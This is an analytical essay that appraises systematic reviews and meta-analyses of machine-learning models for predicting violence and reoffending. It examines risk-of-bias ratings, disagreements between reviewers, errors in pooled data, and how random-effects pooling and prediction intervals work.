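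| Analysis (9) | Did enough people have the outcome? Did the researchers handle numbers and categories properly, include everyone enrolled, and deal with missing data? Did they avoid picking predictors by testing each one alone? Did they allow for complications such as people lost to follow-up? Did they use suitable performance measures and allow for overfitting? Do the final weights match the analysis? |

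Raters answer each question with yes, probably yes, probably no, no or no information, and then rate the domain as low, high or unclear risk. A single "no" is a warning, but raters can still rate the domain as low risk. The whole model is high risk if any domain is high risk, and low risk only if all four domains are. Even if all four are low risk, raters should consider changing the overall rating to high if nobody has validated the model externally, unless the developers used a very large dataset and validated the model internally. Raters also judge applicability, meaning whether the people, predictors and outcome fit the question they want to answer.

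The Chinese hospital study, which had an AUC of 0.96 for aggression, illustrates how the rating works. Cheng and colleagues followed a group of inpatients, so the data source is suitable. The participants domain is low risk, provided the team did not exclude patients too disturbed to complete the questionnaires.

Some patients may already have attacked someone before staff recorded the predictors, so the answer to whether the predictors were measured without knowing the outcome is "probably no". The outcome was measured on a standard scale, which is good, but the same staff made all the assessments, and the outcome period began before they recorded the predictors. Each of these two problems leads to another "probably no", and a strict rater would mark the outcome domain as high risk.

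The study had plenty of aggressive patients (611) for its 19 predictors, and the team tested its models on held-out patients. But it published no calibration results. The overall risk of bias is therefore rated high, though mainly because of the outcome. Parsaei and colleagues rated the same study's risk of bias low in all four domains.

### The 2025 version

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) updated the checklist to cover both regression and machine learning. Its main change was to have raters judge a model's development separately from the test of its accuracy, with 16 questions on the quality of the development and 18 on the risk of bias in the test. A poorly developed model can still be tested fairly. The Canadian random forest for patients with schizophrenia had only 3.7 events per variable, a weak basis for any model, but its cross-validated AUC of 0.63 may be a fair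 estimate of its low accuracy.

Some of the new questions concern faults that are common in machine learning. Raters check for data leakage and check whether researchers repeated every step of development, including the choice of predictors, inside the cross-validation. If a team balanced its data, raters check that it corrected the probabilities afterwards and tested the model on unbalanced data. The Zurich model of violent offending would fail the last check if, as its figures suggest, the test set contained copied or artificial records. Moons and colleagues also want raters to consider throughout the assessment whether a model disadvantages particular groups.

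Kozhevnikova and colleagues cite the 2025 version but seem to have used the 2019 one. They give each study a single rating, and they report whether predictors were chosen one at a time and whether any formed part of the outcome. Those last two points are separate questions only in the 2019 version.

### The ratings

| Review | Studies | High | Unclear | Low | Domain with the most high ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
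| Kozhevnikova and colleagues | 38 | 31 | 4 | 3 | Analysis |
| Parmigiani and colleagues | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | Participants |
| Parsaei and colleagues | 18 | 16 | 0 | 2 | Analysis |

The figure of four unclear ratings in the Oxford review comes from subtracting the high and low ratings from the total. Kozhevnikova and colleagues criticise small samples and missing calibration. They also criticise eight studies for not describing how they sampled people, as violent people may have been overrepresented.

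They name only one of the three low-risk studies, the one on Kentucky and Florida, but a reader can work out the others. The three studies contain five models, and only two studies on the whole list contributed two models each: the Kentucky study and the one by Zeng, Ustun and Rudin. Both must therefore be in the group. Kozhevnikova and colleagues add that the low-risk models used gradient boosting or support vector machines. As those two studies used boosting, the third must have used a support vector machine. Of the five candidates, only Tollenaar and van der Heijden's has a published calibration result and more than 20 events per variable. (The review's counts for that study are wrong, but the ratio is probably well above 20 on the correct ones too.)

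A risk-of-bias rating reflects how far a study's results can be trusted, not how well its model works. The Kentucky model's two-year AUC fell to 0.652 in Florida, and the low risk-of-bias rating is a reason to believe that figure.

Kozhevnikova and colleagues also describe the overall rule differently from Wolff and colleagues. They say a study is high risk if at least one domain is high *and* nobody has validated the model externally. Taken literally, this means a study with a faulty analysis would avoid a high-risk rating if its model had been externally validated, whereas in PROBAST a missing external validation can only make a rating worse. The army model, with 12.9 events per variable, might have received a better rating under the reworded rule. The article gives only totals, so readers cannot tell whether any rating changed.

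Parmigiani and colleagues were strictest about where the data came from. They rated five of their eight studies at high risk of bias solely because the researchers used existing records, which were collected for other purposes and without a protocol. One of the five tested models across two Dutch hospitals and is among the most informative tests in this field. Its rating seems too harsh, since a model that will run on routine notes needs to be tested on them. Kozhevnikova and colleagues also object to existing records, but count the problem under the outcome domain.

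Parsaei and colleagues required at least 20 people with the outcome for each predictor. By the counts in their table, only Cheng's study, with 32, meets this standard among the four that passed their analysis domain. The others have about 13, 2 and 0.2. Parsaei and colleagues rated two studies low risk overall, Cheng's and the one with 2 people per predictor, which covered 397 male inpatients in China. The second study's eight algorithms had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.67, so the two low-risk studies are near opposite ends of the range of AUCs.

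### Different ratings for the same papers

Three papers appear in both of the smaller reviews:

| Paper | Raters | Participants | Predictors | Outcome | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gou and others (brain scans) | Parmigiani | Low | High | Low | High |
| | Parsaei | Low | High | Low | High |
| Kirchebner and colleagues (stress) | Parmigiani | High | Low | Low | Low |
| | Parsaei | Unclear | High | High | Low |
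| K. Z. Wang and others (Canada) | Parmigiani | Low | Low | High | Low |
| | Parsaei | Low | Low | Low | High |

All six overall ratings are high risk, but the two teams agreed on only seven of the 12 domain ratings. They also give different reasons for distrusting the Canadian paper. Parmigiani and colleagues could not find a clear account of how its researchers measured violence. Parsaei and colleagues describe a measure based on physical violence documented in patients' records, and object instead to the small sample. Parmigiani's team is not fully consistent on this paper, because its text criticises the source of data but its table rates the participants domain as low risk.

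One cause of such differences is that the 2019 question about sample size requires only a "reasonable" number of people with the outcome, and Parmigiani and colleagues set no threshold. They failed one study with very many predictors for its 75 patients and another that did not report how many people had the outcome, but they passed the Canadian study, which had 3.7 events per variable.

They also passed the Ontario study of forensic patients by Watts, Moulden and colleagues, which has 5.5 events per variable in the Oxford review. Kozhevnikova and colleagues recorded a boosting model from this study with an accuracy of 0.57, while Parmigiani and colleagues recorded the elastic net that separated sexual from violent offenders with an AUC of 0.88. That comparison had only 124 sexual offenders for 156 predictors, or 0.8 per predictor. Elastic net limits overfitting, which may justify some leniency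 but hardly a clean pass. Wolff and colleagues want a separate rating for each model, and a single rating per paper doesn't show which model the reviewers rated.

Raters also confuse bias with applicability. Parsaei and colleagues rated eight studies, all from the Zurich project, at high risk of bias for outcome, largely because the definition of violence or the comparison group did not match their own question. A study can accurately measure an outcome that does not fit a review's question, and PROBAST has a separate applicability rating for that mismatch. Parsaei's team also criticised one Zurich study for counting verbal aggression as violence, although the team's own inclusion criteria do the same.

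### Whether a high rating predicts poor performance

Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale validation of the Prediction model Risk Of Bias ASsessment Tool (PROBAST)*, tested the checklist and a shorter version of it on published models for heart disease. Models rated as having a high risk of bias were worse at ranking patients. This supports taking the ratings seriously, but the result is an average across models from another field, and nobody has repeated the test on models that predict violence.

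Bias tends to inflate the published AUCs for violence, so they cannot settle the question. If the three studies at low risk of bias are the ones identified above, their five models have a median AUC of 0.73, compared with about 0.77 for the other 24 models with a reported AUC. All five AUCs above 0.90 come from studies that were not rated low risk. A model at high risk of bias may therefore have a higher published AUC but predict less accurately for new people.

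A rating shared by 31 of 38 studies also doesn't help much in choosing between them. The answers to the individual questions are more useful because readers can use them to tell which problems are fixable. For example, a service can fix poor calibration by collecting local outcomes, but it can't repair a study whose predictors include the outcome.

### How carefully the reviewers worked

The Oxford team screened studies less thoroughly than it had planned in its protocol. The second reviewer checked only a random fifth of the full texts, as well as of the titles and abstracts. If a single reviewer missed four of 40 eligible studies, a second reviewer who checked a fifth of the records would on average see only about one of the four.

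The protocol also promised that at least two people would extract the data independently, but Stefaniya Kozhevnikova extracted them and Giulio Scola verified them afterwards. This is weaker because a checker who can already see a number tends to accept it. That may be why the wrong external AUCs for Kentucky and the wrong counts for the Dutch study were missed. Parmigiani and colleagues did have two people extract and rate everything independently, which helps catch slips, but their ratings still depend on judgements that are open to dispute.

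Seena Fazel, the Oxford review's senior author, also has a stake in the subject. He led the development of OxRec, which estimates the risk of violent reoffending after release from prison, and of OxMIV, the tool that researchers tested on Dutch patients. Both use regression. The review leaves out regression models and advises researchers to prefer simpler methods for routine data, which favours the kind of tool Fazel builds. The advice is still sound, since independent comparisons in medicine reached similar conclusions.

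### Who builds the models

Kozhevnikova and colleagues also examined the research teams. Of the 37 multi-author studies that were not doctoral theses, six had both a computer scientist and a specialist in mental health or criminology among the first, second and senior authors. Computer scientists led nine of the others, and mental health specialists or criminologists led the remaining 22.

Studies led mainly by clinicians tended to have more problems in the analysis. Computer scientists led most of the low-risk studies and did better technical work, but they often explored what a method could do instead of addressing a problem that a ward or probation service has. The Oxford team recommends that clinicians and computer scientists work together more closely and involve statisticians and ethicists.

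### The verdict on using the models

Kozhevnikova and colleagues conclude that they cannot recommend any of the 40 models for use. They were milder in the abstract of their preprint, writing that black-box models "may show promise for identifying high-risk individuals". In the journal abstract, they left this out and called the models' clinical utility poor. Only the tone changed, because they also recommended no current model in the preprint's conclusion.

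The verdict is also reasonable for the low-risk studies, but for different reasons. The Kentucky model performed poorly in Florida. The models by Zeng, Ustun and Rudin were trained on data from prisoners released in 1994, and the review includes no external test of them or of the Dutch model.

Better-built models would still need further studies before routine use. Kozhevnikova and colleagues list studies of feasibility, acceptability, cost-effectiveness and impact. On a hospital ward, a model is feasible if the predictors reach the system in time for a nurse to act on the score, and acceptable if staff and patients will tolerate it. An impact study compares care with and without the model. A hospital group with 20 wards could give the scores to ten of them, chosen at random, and count assaults in all 20. Even an accurate model might not reduce assaults, for example if nurses were already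 watching the patients it flagged.

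## Combining results across studies, and why this often fails

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of two or more studies. It can estimate how well a model ranks people on average, and how much that varies from place to place, if several teams have tested the same model in different places. Kozhevnikova and colleagues did not attempt one because the studies they reviewed were too heterogeneous, meaning that the results differed by more than chance would produce. Watts and colleagues pooled nine studies and reported an AUC of 0.816. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) begins with a section headed "Do not start here!", because a pooled result can mislead badly if reviewers have not first worked out which studies belong together.

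### How random-effects pooling works

Most methods take a weighted average of the studies' results. AUCs need converting first, because they cannot exceed 1 and bunch together near the top of the scale. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* (2018) found that the spread of AUCs across studies was often lopsided, and that the logit transformation brought it much closer to the bell curve that the method assumes:

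logit(AUC) = ln(AUC / (1 − AUC))

An AUC of 0.50 becomes 0, 0.72 becomes 0.94 and 0.96 becomes 3.18. Each study also needs a standard error (SE), which measures how much its result would vary if researchers repeated it with new people. A 95% confidence interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so a reader can work backwards from the published limits:

SE = (logit(upper limit) − logit(lower limit)) / 3.92

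If every study were estimating the same AUC, the best weight for each would be w = 1/SE², which gives more precise studies more influence. This is a common-effect (or fixed-effect) analysis. It rarely suits prediction models, because a model may rank people better in one population than in another. A random-effects analysis allows for this by assuming two layers of variation:

observed result of a study ~ Normal(true result for that study, SE²)

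true result for that study ~ Normal(average of all true results, tau²)

Tau² is the variance between the studies' true results. *External validation, update and development of prediction models for pre-eclampsia*, a plan for testing models of a pregnancy complication on many datasets, uses a meta-analysis that allows for this variance because the mix of patients differs between datasets.

To estimate tau², the analyst first measures how far the k studies lie from their common-effect average:

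Q = Σ w × (result − average)²

If chance alone separated the studies, Q would be about k − 1. The excess gives two figures, both set to zero if Q is smaller than k − 1:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

tau² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw)

I² is the share of the variation between study results that exceeds what chance would produce, and tau² is the size of that excess. The formula for tau² is the DerSimonian–Laird method, the simplest of several. Each study then gets a new weight, 1/(SE² + tau²). The pooled result is the weighted average of the study results, and its standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of the weights.

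The confidence interval around the pooled result shows how precisely the analyst has estimated the average. It does not show what to expect in a new place. That requires a prediction interval:

pooled result ± t × √(tau² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the pooled result, and t comes from a t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, which makes the interval wider when there are few studies. *Prediction models for incident stroke in the community* describes the prediction interval as the possible range of a model's performance in a new validation.

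### Four models of violent reoffending

Only seven of the 29 AUCs in the Oxford table have a confidence interval. Four of those seven are in the violent recidivism group, which looks the most consistent, so it makes the most sense to try pooling there.

| Study | AUC (95% interval) | Logit | SE | Common-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grann and Långström, Sweden | 0.72 (0.65–0.79) | 0.944 | 0.180 | 19% | 21% |
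| Liu and colleagues, UK | 0.71 (0.66–0.75) | 0.895 | 0.111 | 50% | 43% |
| Pelham and colleagues, US | 0.78 (0.71–0.84) | 1.266 | 0.195 | 16% | 19% |
| Salo and colleagues, Finland | 0.77 (0.70–0.84) | 1.208 | 0.207 | 14% | 17% |

The common-effect average is 1.010 on the logit scale, an AUC of 0.73. Q is 3.84, and chance alone would give about 3, so I² is 0.84/3.84, or 22%, and tau² is 0.0078. Random-effects weights raise the average to 1.029, an AUC of 0.74, because they give less weight to Liu's lower result. The AUC's confidence interval is 0.70 to 0.77, and its prediction interval is 0.62 to 0.83.

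An I² based on four studies is very uncertain, so these figures are less reassuring than they look. Here the data are compatible with any I² from 0% to about 88%.

The bigger difficulty is that 0.74 is an average across four different models, so a prison service cannot take it as the accuracy of any one model it might install. Grann and Långström's neural network used the ten historical items of the HCR-20 to predict reconviction among violent offenders with a mental disorder. Pelham's network scored schoolboys using their teachers' ratings. Salo's random forest used a 52-item form that Finnish prison staff fill in, and Liu's network used 20 predictors on British prisoners.

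Nobody has tested any of the four models on people from another place or period, so the pooled figure averages four results, each from a team's own data. At least one of those results may also be a favourable choice, because Watts and colleagues list AUCs from 0.51 to 0.73 for the neural networks in the Swedish study, and the Oxford table gives 0.72. The prediction interval of 0.62 to 0.83 is therefore a forecast for the next team that builds a model and tests it on its own data, not for a service that adopts one of these four.

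### How more studies change the picture

The other three AUCs with an interval come from Sonnweber's study of offenders in Zurich (0.76), the HARM study of forensic patients in Ontario (0.91) and the Chinese hospital study (0.96). Adding all three changes the results greatly. The table also includes two other combinations.

| Models pooled | AUC (95% confidence interval) | I² | tau | 95% prediction interval |
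|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four reoffending models | 0.74 (0.70–0.77) | 22% | 0.09 | 0.62–0.83 |
| The four and Sonnweber's | 0.74 (0.71–0.77) | 7% | 0.05 | 0.68–0.79 |
| The four and two large American models | 0.75 (0.70–0.78) | 97% | 0.23 | 0.59–0.86 |
| All seven with an interval | 0.83 (0.72–0.90) | 96% | 0.83 | 0.32–0.98 |

With all seven studies included, the prediction interval runs from well below chance to nearly perfect, so the pooled 0.83 can't be used to predict what a new study would find. Tau² is also now so large that the standard errors barely affect the weights, and every study gets between 13.7% and 14.8%. The HARM study, with 26 aggressive patients, counts almost as much as Liu's, with 343 reconvicted men.

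The seven studies also show why the logit scale matters. The Chinese study's interval, 0.94 to 0.97, is narrow partly because its AUC is close to the maximum of 1. In a common-effect analysis of the raw AUCs, this single-hospital study would get 69% of the weight, compared with 13% on the logit scale.

Adding only Sonnweber's study lowers I² from 22% to 7%, even though her model sorted people who had already offended by type of offence, while the other four estimated who would offend. I² is low because the AUCs happen to be similar. It doesn't measure whether the studies addressed the same question, so a low value is no evidence that pooling them made sense.

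A high I² can also mislead. Adding the two large American models, the one by Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (AUC 0.72) and the two-year Kentucky model (0.78), raises I² to 97%, but the pooled AUC barely moves and the prediction interval is only slightly wider than with four studies. The Oxford table gives no published interval for either AUC, so the calculation uses standard errors estimated from the numbers of people with and without the outcome. With thousands of reoffenders in each study, these errors are so small that the 0.06 gap between the models cannot be chance. I² is the proportion of variation due to real differences between studies rather than chance, so it rises when studies become more precise, even if their true results differ no more than before. The prediction interval is a better guide to how much performance varies.

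Many reviewers ignore these differences. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* examined 31 medical reviews published by Cochrane, none of which had used a random-effects model. In 26 of them, the variation between studies was potentially moderate or large. Ignoring such variation makes the confidence interval too narrow. For the seven violence models, the common-effect interval would be 0.78 to 0.82, which excludes six of the seven AUCs.

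### What stands in the way

The most obvious obstacle to combining the studies is that they predict different outcomes. Splitting them by outcome, as the Oxford review does, leaves few studies in each group, and those still differ. The violent recidivism group includes studies of schoolboys, men convicted of sexual offences and people awaiting trial, with follow-up ranging from six months to about two decades. The length of follow-up alone can change the AUC, as it did in Kentucky.

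Missing standard errors are a more practical problem. Besides the seven AUCs with an interval, five come with a standard deviation and 17 have neither. A standard deviation in these papers usually describes how much the AUC varied between test slices or repeated runs, which is not the same as its standard error. The Canadian study of 275 patients with schizophrenia illustrates the danger. Parsaei and colleagues list an AUC of 0.63 ± 0.005 for its random forest. If A is the AUC, n₁ the number of violent people and n₀ the number of others, a widely used formula estimates the standard error:

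SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀)

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). With 103 violent patients and 172 others, the standard error is 0.035, seven times the published figure. Because weights depend on the square of the standard error, an analyst who entered 0.005 would give this study 50 times too much weight in a common-effect analysis.

The same formula can estimate the missing standard error for studies that report only an AUC and the numbers of people. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with acute on chronic liver failure*, a recent medical review, estimated missing standard errors from the number of events and the sample size. This will not work for the text models in the Oxford table for which the Oxford review gives no number of cases.

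The last obstacle, which no calculation can remove, is that too few studies have tested the same model. The liver failure review pooled results for a model only if researchers had externally validated it in at least three independent datasets. *A guide to systematic review and meta-analysis of prediction model performance* (2017) likewise covers the evidence on one specific model, and its worked example is a score for predicting deaths after heart bypass surgery. Kozhevnikova and colleagues found no black-box violence model with more than one external validation, so none of the models in their table meets the liver review's threshold for pooling.

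### The pooled AUC of 0.816

Watts and colleagues pooled the studies' sensitivity and specificity rather than their published AUCs. Their bivariate method models the two together because lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. It fits a curve through the studies' results, and the area under that curve is 0.816. The average sensitivity was 73.3% and the average specificity 72.9%. The confidence interval for the AUC is 0.745 to 0.875 in their results table but 0.706 to 0.882 in the abstract.

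Sensitivity and specificity varied far more across the nine studies than chance would explain. The test statistics were 281 for sensitivity and 383 for specificity, and chance alone would give about 8. If the variation came from studies using different cut-offs, those with higher sensitivity should also have more false positives. The correlation between the two was only 0.15, with an interval from −0.57 to 0.74, so there is little sign of that pattern, and the studies probably differ in more basic ways.

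Only two of the nine studies forecast violence. Thomas and colleagues followed 780 British patients with psychosis for two years and recorded violence, and Linaker and Iversen predicted violence on a maximum-security ward from patients' behaviour in the previous 24 hours. Two other studies predicted any reoffending. Delfin and colleagues did so for 44 forensic patients, using brain scans and clinical risk factors, and Pflueger and colleagues for 259 offenders. The remaining five studies looked at past acts. They are the four sorting studies counted earlier and one by Kirchebner's team, which classed patients as reoffenders if they already had a record before their current offence.

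The next table compares the figures that Watts and colleagues pooled with those in their descriptive table of the studies. Each pair gives sensitivity and specificity, in percent.

| Study | What the model predicted or sorted by | Pooled | Described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delfin and colleagues | Any reoffending | 75.0 / 84.5 | 75 / 86 |
| Pflueger and colleagues | Any reoffending | 84.1 / 86.0 | 84 / 86 |
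| Kirchebner and colleagues (reoffending) | Earlier criminal record | 83.0 / 73.9 | 83 / 74 |
| Kirchebner and colleagues (stress) | Violent or other offence | 82.6 / 80.1 | 80.5 / 71.2 |
| Sonnweber and colleagues | Violent or other offence | 72.7 / 62.5 | 72.7 / 62.9 |
| Ontario study of forensic patients | Sexual or other offence | 87.3 / 60.5 | 83.2 / 60.0 |
| Canadian study of 275 patients | Violence in patients' records | 63.0 / 32.1 | 63 / 32 |
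| Thomas and colleagues | Violence within two years | 54.5 / 82.3 | 19 / 96 |
| Linaker and Iversen | Violence on the ward | 98.5 / 81.1 | 81.3 / 100 |

The Canadian entry agrees with the descriptive table, but both are wrong. Watts and colleagues list a sensitivity of 63% ± 0.005 and a specificity of 32% ± 0.008, whereas Parsaei and colleagues and Parmigiani and colleagues both give a sensitivity of 32% and a specificity of 80%. The latter figures imply that the model classified 33 of 103 violent patients and 138 of 172 others correctly. That is 62% of everyone, which matches the study's reported accuracy, while the figures listed by Watts and colleagues would give 44%. The values were probably shifted by one column, because the table by Parsaei and colleagues gives an AUC of 0.63 ± 0.005 and a sensitivity of 0.32 ± 0.008, with the same margins of error. As entered, the model does worse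 than chance, because it flags 63% of the violent patients and 68% of the others.

The pooled analysis appears to have swapped the sensitivity and specificity for Linaker and Iversen. The descriptive table and the text both give a sensitivity of 81.3% and a specificity of 100%. The 81.3% matches 26 of the 32 violent patients, but no whole number of the other 62. The pooled analysis, however, uses a sensitivity of 98.5%, which is 32 out of 32 after a standard correction for perfect scores, (32 + 0.5)/(32 + 1).

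The entry for Thomas and colleagues has a different fault. Watts and colleagues seem to have entered the predictive values in place of sensitivity and specificity. Of the 780 patients, 158 became violent. With a sensitivity of 19% and a specificity of 96%, the model flagged 30 of them and wrongly flagged 25 of the other 622. So 30 of the 55 flagged patients became violent (54.5%), and 597 of the 725 not flagged did not (82.3%). These two percentages are the ones pooled as sensitivity and specificity. As a result, the model appears in the meta-analysis to catch more than half of violent patients, although it missed about four in five.

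The outcome is reversed in the Ontario study, where a "positive" was a patient who had *not* committed a sexual offence. The study's positive predictive value of 95% is possible only with this definition, because only 124 of the 1,240 patients were sexual offenders. The 83% sensitivity is therefore the share of the other offenders whom the model correctly identified, and it was included in the average sensitivity for criminal and violent outcomes.

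Correcting the Canadian, Thomas and Linaker entries lowers the plain average of the nine sensitivities from 78% to 69% and raises that of the specificities from 71% to 80%. The models then appear to raise far fewer false alarms but miss many more cases. The corrections have little effect on overall accuracy as measured by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a flag among people with the outcome divided by the odds of a flag among those without it. Watts and colleagues report a pooled ratio of 9.57. Recalculating it from the published percentages gives about 10, or about 11 after the three corrections. The pooled AUC would probably rise a little too, because the errors had put one model below chance.

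Even with corrected figures, the average would not be meaningful. In the two studies that forecast violence, one model identified 81% of violent patients with no false alarms on a ward of 94 people, and the other identified 19%, so their average would not describe how well either model performed.

The pool also counts some patients twice. Sonnweber's study and Kirchebner's study of stress used the same 370 patients, as Watts and colleagues acknowledge. Kirchebner's other study, of 344 offenders with schizophrenia, probably includes some of them too. Watts and colleagues also treated some results as more precise than they were. Sonnweber's team tested its final model on about 30% of its sample, but the meta-analysis gives the sensitivity an interval as narrow as if the team had tested the model on all 294 violent patients. In a separate pool of accuracies, the Canadian study's accuracy is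 47.0%, with an interval from 46.5% to 47.5%. With 275 patients, the interval should extend about six points either side.

Eleven of the 20 studies in the review were not pooled, mostly because they reported an AUC without sensitivity and specificity. The pool covers 2,428 patients, whereas the excluded Texan hospital study alone had 29,841 records. The review gives an AUC for six of the excluded studies, and in five of them the best AUC was below 0.816. Watts and colleagues also excluded the Dutch study that tested each hospital's model at the other hospital, saying it did not report sensitivity and specificity, although their own descriptive table gives both.

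The same approach is common in related fields. Wen, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Can machine learning predict non-suicidal self-injury?*, pooled results from 12 studies and found an AUC of 0.83 for ensemble models, such as random forests and boosting. In 2025, Spittal and colleagues published a meta-analysis of machine learning for predicting suicide and self-harm. Averages like these can describe a field's overall performance if the inputs are right, but a hospital still has to find out how well the model it chooses works.

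### Ranks, plain averages and description

Parsaei and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by comparing algorithms only within studies. In each of 11 studies, they ranked the algorithms by AUC and by accuracy, then averaged each algorithm's ranks across studies. This is sensible in principle, since all the algorithms in a study are tested on the same patients and outcome. Gradient boosting came first for AUC, with an average rank of 1.72, followed by naive Bayes (2.54), support vector machines (3.37) and logistic regression (3.90).

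Seven of the 11 studies drew on the same Swiss project, so the ranking largely describes which algorithm suits one clinic's records. Gradient boosting was ranked in only two studies from elsewhere. In the Canadian study of 275 patients, it tied for fifth place with an AUC of 0.63, only 0.01 below the four leaders. A trivial difference like this can affect a ranking as much as a large one. In Sonnweber's study, the figures for gradient boosting apparently came from the final test and those for the other algorithms from the training part, so even the comparison within that study was unequal.

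The rescaling adds another distortion. Because some studies compared four algorithms and others nine, Parsaei and colleagues multiplied each rank by 7 and divided it by the number of algorithms compared. First place among four then becomes 1.75, and second place among nine becomes 1.56. Lower is better, so the second-best of nine algorithms scores better than the best of four. The random forest in the Chinese hospital study was penalised in this way, scoring 1.75 despite having the best AUC of four methods.

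Travaini and colleagues averaged the best scores from their 12 studies, getting 0.74 for AUC and 0.81 for accuracy. A plain average gives every study the same weight, however precise it is, so a study of 853 young offenders in Catalonia counts as much as one of 27,772 people released from prison in Minnesota. The averages also combine scores for general, sexual, violent and drug reoffending. Two of the 12 studies used the same Dutch records, which supply both of the scores for sexual reoffending and two of the three AUCs for violent reoffending. The average accuracy is even less useful, because it includes 0.96 for sexual reoffending in the Netherlands, where predicting that nobody would reoffend is right about as often. The average AUC matches the pooled figure for the four reoffending models above, but this does not confirm either result, since both are averages of dissimilar results.

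Kozhevnikova and colleagues chose narrative synthesis. They grouped the studies by outcome, tabulated the results and described the patterns in words. This avoids a misleading average and keeps every figure attached to its study. But a written description is less strictly tied to the numbers than a formula is, so a review can call three very different calibration results similar. A forest plot would have helped, because it shows each study's AUC and interval on its own line, letting readers judge how far the intervals overlap. Reviewers can leave out the pooled result at the bottom.

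### Where pooling works

Results for older risk assessment instruments are easier to pool than those for black-box models, because many teams have tested the same fixed instrument. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023), which also had Fazel as senior author, reviewed 50 studies of patients discharged from secure hospitals. The team pooled results on the logit scale, separately for each instrument and outcome, and only where there were at least three validations. Each validation had to be independent of the instrument's developers and include at least 100 patients.

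That left 29 validations from 19 studies. The abstract describes all 29 as tests for violent recidivism, but the results section lists 20 for violent, six for general and three for sexual recidivism.

| Instrument | Outcome | Validations | Range of AUCs | Pooled AUC (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H10 | Violent | 3 | 0.61–0.76 | 0.72 (0.65–0.79) | 0% |
| HCR-20, version 2 | Violent | 9 | 0.63–0.77 | 0.69 (0.65–0.72) | 0% |
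| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide | Violent | 4 | 0.57–0.74 | 0.69 (0.63–0.75) | 0% |
| Static-99 | Violent | 4 | 0.54–0.69 | 0.64 (0.53–0.73) | 45% |
| HCR-20, version 2 | General | 3 or more | Not given | 0.69 (0.65–0.72) | 0% |
| PCL-SV, a screening version of a psychopathy checklist | General | 3 or more | Not given | 0.67 (0.56–0.77) | 21% |
| Static-99 | Sexual | 3 | Not given | 0.66 (0.57–0.74) | 0% |

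If tau² is zero, as the I² of 0% implies, the prediction interval for the HCR-20 is about 0.65 to 0.73. A secure hospital that starts using it can expect an AUC in that range for violent reoffending after discharge. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide has the same pooled AUC of 0.69, but its prediction interval is wider, about 0.54 to 0.81, because it has only four validations.

An I² of 0% does not prove that an instrument works equally well everywhere. The four AUCs for the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide ranged from 0.57 to 0.74, but the studies were small enough for chance to explain the gap. Pooling also cannot fix flaws in the original studies. Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias, and only one reported calibration, so a service knows roughly how well these instruments rank patients but not whether their predicted probabilities are accurate. Across all the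 studies of violent recidivism, including small ones and those by the instruments' own developers, AUCs ranged from 0.39 to 0.86.

Grann and Långström gave their black-box neural network the ten items of the H10, the historical part of the HCR-20. The network had an AUC of 0.72 on their own data, and three independent tests of the H10 also average 0.72. The patients were different, so this is not a direct comparison, but the results give no sign that the network predicted violence better than the H10 does from the same items.

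A 2026 meta-analysis of the revised Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG-R) combined 15 studies with 3,932 participants. For violent reoffending, the pooled AUC was 0.72 and I² was 0%, whether or not the definition included sexual offences. The pooled AUC was 0.65 for sexual reoffending and 0.71 for reoffending of any kind, where I² was 69%. Dividing the studies into those with shorter and longer follow-up did not explain the differences between their results for reoffending of any kind.

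Even for one fixed instrument, an average applies only to the kind of outcome its studies measured. Two of the 15 studies tested the VRAG-R on violence inside hospitals, and it did not predict who would be violent in either study. A ward manager who relied on the 0.72 from studies of reoffending would expect the instrument to work in hospitals too.
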